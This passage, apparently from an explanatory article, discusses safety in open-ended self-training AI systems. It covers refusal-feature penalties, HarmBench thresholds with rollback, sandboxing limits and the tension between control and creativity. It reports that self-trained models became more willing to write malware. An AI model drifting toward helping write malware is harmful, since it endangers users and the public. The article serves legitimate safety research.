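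The list of banned packages is the closest thing to a content filter here, but it protects the computer that runs the programs and doesn't affect whether the model will later write malware for a user. A stricter filter on harmful subject matter wouldn't obviously have helped either, since Shao and colleagues found no harmful content to remove.

Some systems also use a language model to judge which tasks are worthwhile. OMNI chooses tasks using a model of what people find interesting, and OMNI-EPIC, which Faldor and colleagues published in 2025, extends the idea to environments written as code. Difficulty scores don't measure whether a task is worthwhile, so a model could produce endless sums with slightly larger numbers, all solvable about half the time but not worth much. R-Zero's repetition penalty catches only questions with similar wording. But judging interest is a poor safety check,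 because a task about getting past a security system could be both new and interesting.

#### Testing the model instead

Shao and colleagues recommend running a fixed set of safety tests on a self-modified model before anyone uses it, and going back to an earlier version if it fails. By their figures, a minimum score of 64% on HarmBench would have ruled out the smaller base model, which fell to 59.5%. They also tried to repair that model by training it on 1,000 pairs of responses chosen for safety. This recovered most of the loss, but the new score of 62.75% was still below the minimum.

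Liu and colleagues try to prevent the loss of safety during training. They first find a group of features, less than 2% of the total, that make the original model more likely to refuse harmful requests. During self-training, they add a penalty that grows as the activity of those features moves away from its original values. They report that this preserved safety much better than rewarding safe answers did, with little loss of ability.

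They also prove that if the penalty term stays below ε, the average probability of refusing changes by at most C√ε, where C depends on the model. If a model starts at 97% and the floor is 95%, C√ε must be at most 0.02. The penalty doesn't guarantee that ε will stay that small, so the engineers would still have to test the finished model.

### Creativity and control

Open-ended systems are meant to keep producing new things indefinitely, and researchers who work on them value them because nobody can predict the results. Zhao and colleagues argue that if AI comes to exceed human intelligence, it may have little left to learn from tasks designed by people. In a smaller example from POET, a crouching walker learned to stand up by spending time on a course with stumps, which nobody had planned. A filter that banned stumps because walkers kept falling over them would have prevented it from learning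 this way.

The same unpredictability makes such systems hard to control. Engineers could test for every harmful outcome if they could list them all in advance, but a system that predictable wouldn't produce much that was new. Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman wrote about the difficulty of control in *Open questions in creating safe open-ended AI: Tensions between control and creativity* (2020). Lehman had also worked on POET, so the concern comes from inside the field. In *Safety is essential for responsible open-ended systems* (2025), Ivaxi Sheth and colleagues also discuss how hard it is to predict open-ended AI and keep it aligned with what people want. Shao and colleagues present their measurements as evidence for these earlier, mostly conceptual arguments.

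Sandboxing addresses worries about what the worlds generated by open-ended search might do, but not worries about changes in the trained model, which leaves the sandbox when people start using it. DiCode's language model can rearrange Craftax but can't invent new physics, and Absolute Zero's programs can't use the banned packages. The coding exercises in Absolute Zero were harmless, but the models that trained on them became more willing to write malware.

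Some limits on generation hold back discovery, but others don't. Removing R-Zero's difficulty filter lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's average from 49.1 to 47.4 in maths and from 31.2 to 26.7 in general reasoning. In DiCode, restricting the language model to choosing only the goal removed most of the benefit over ordinary training. Zhao and colleagues accept that excluding programs with random outputs rules out a larger class of behaviours, which they hope to include later, but they haven't measured the effect of leaving them out.

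None of these limits was designed to keep the trained model safe, so the results only roughly indicate how much ability a model would lose under a safety filter. Liu and colleagues provide a more relevant comparison. They restricted the model's internal features but let it write any task the training method allowed, and they report a small loss of ability. If the loss is also small in larger models, engineers could protect refusals without narrowing the search for new tasks.
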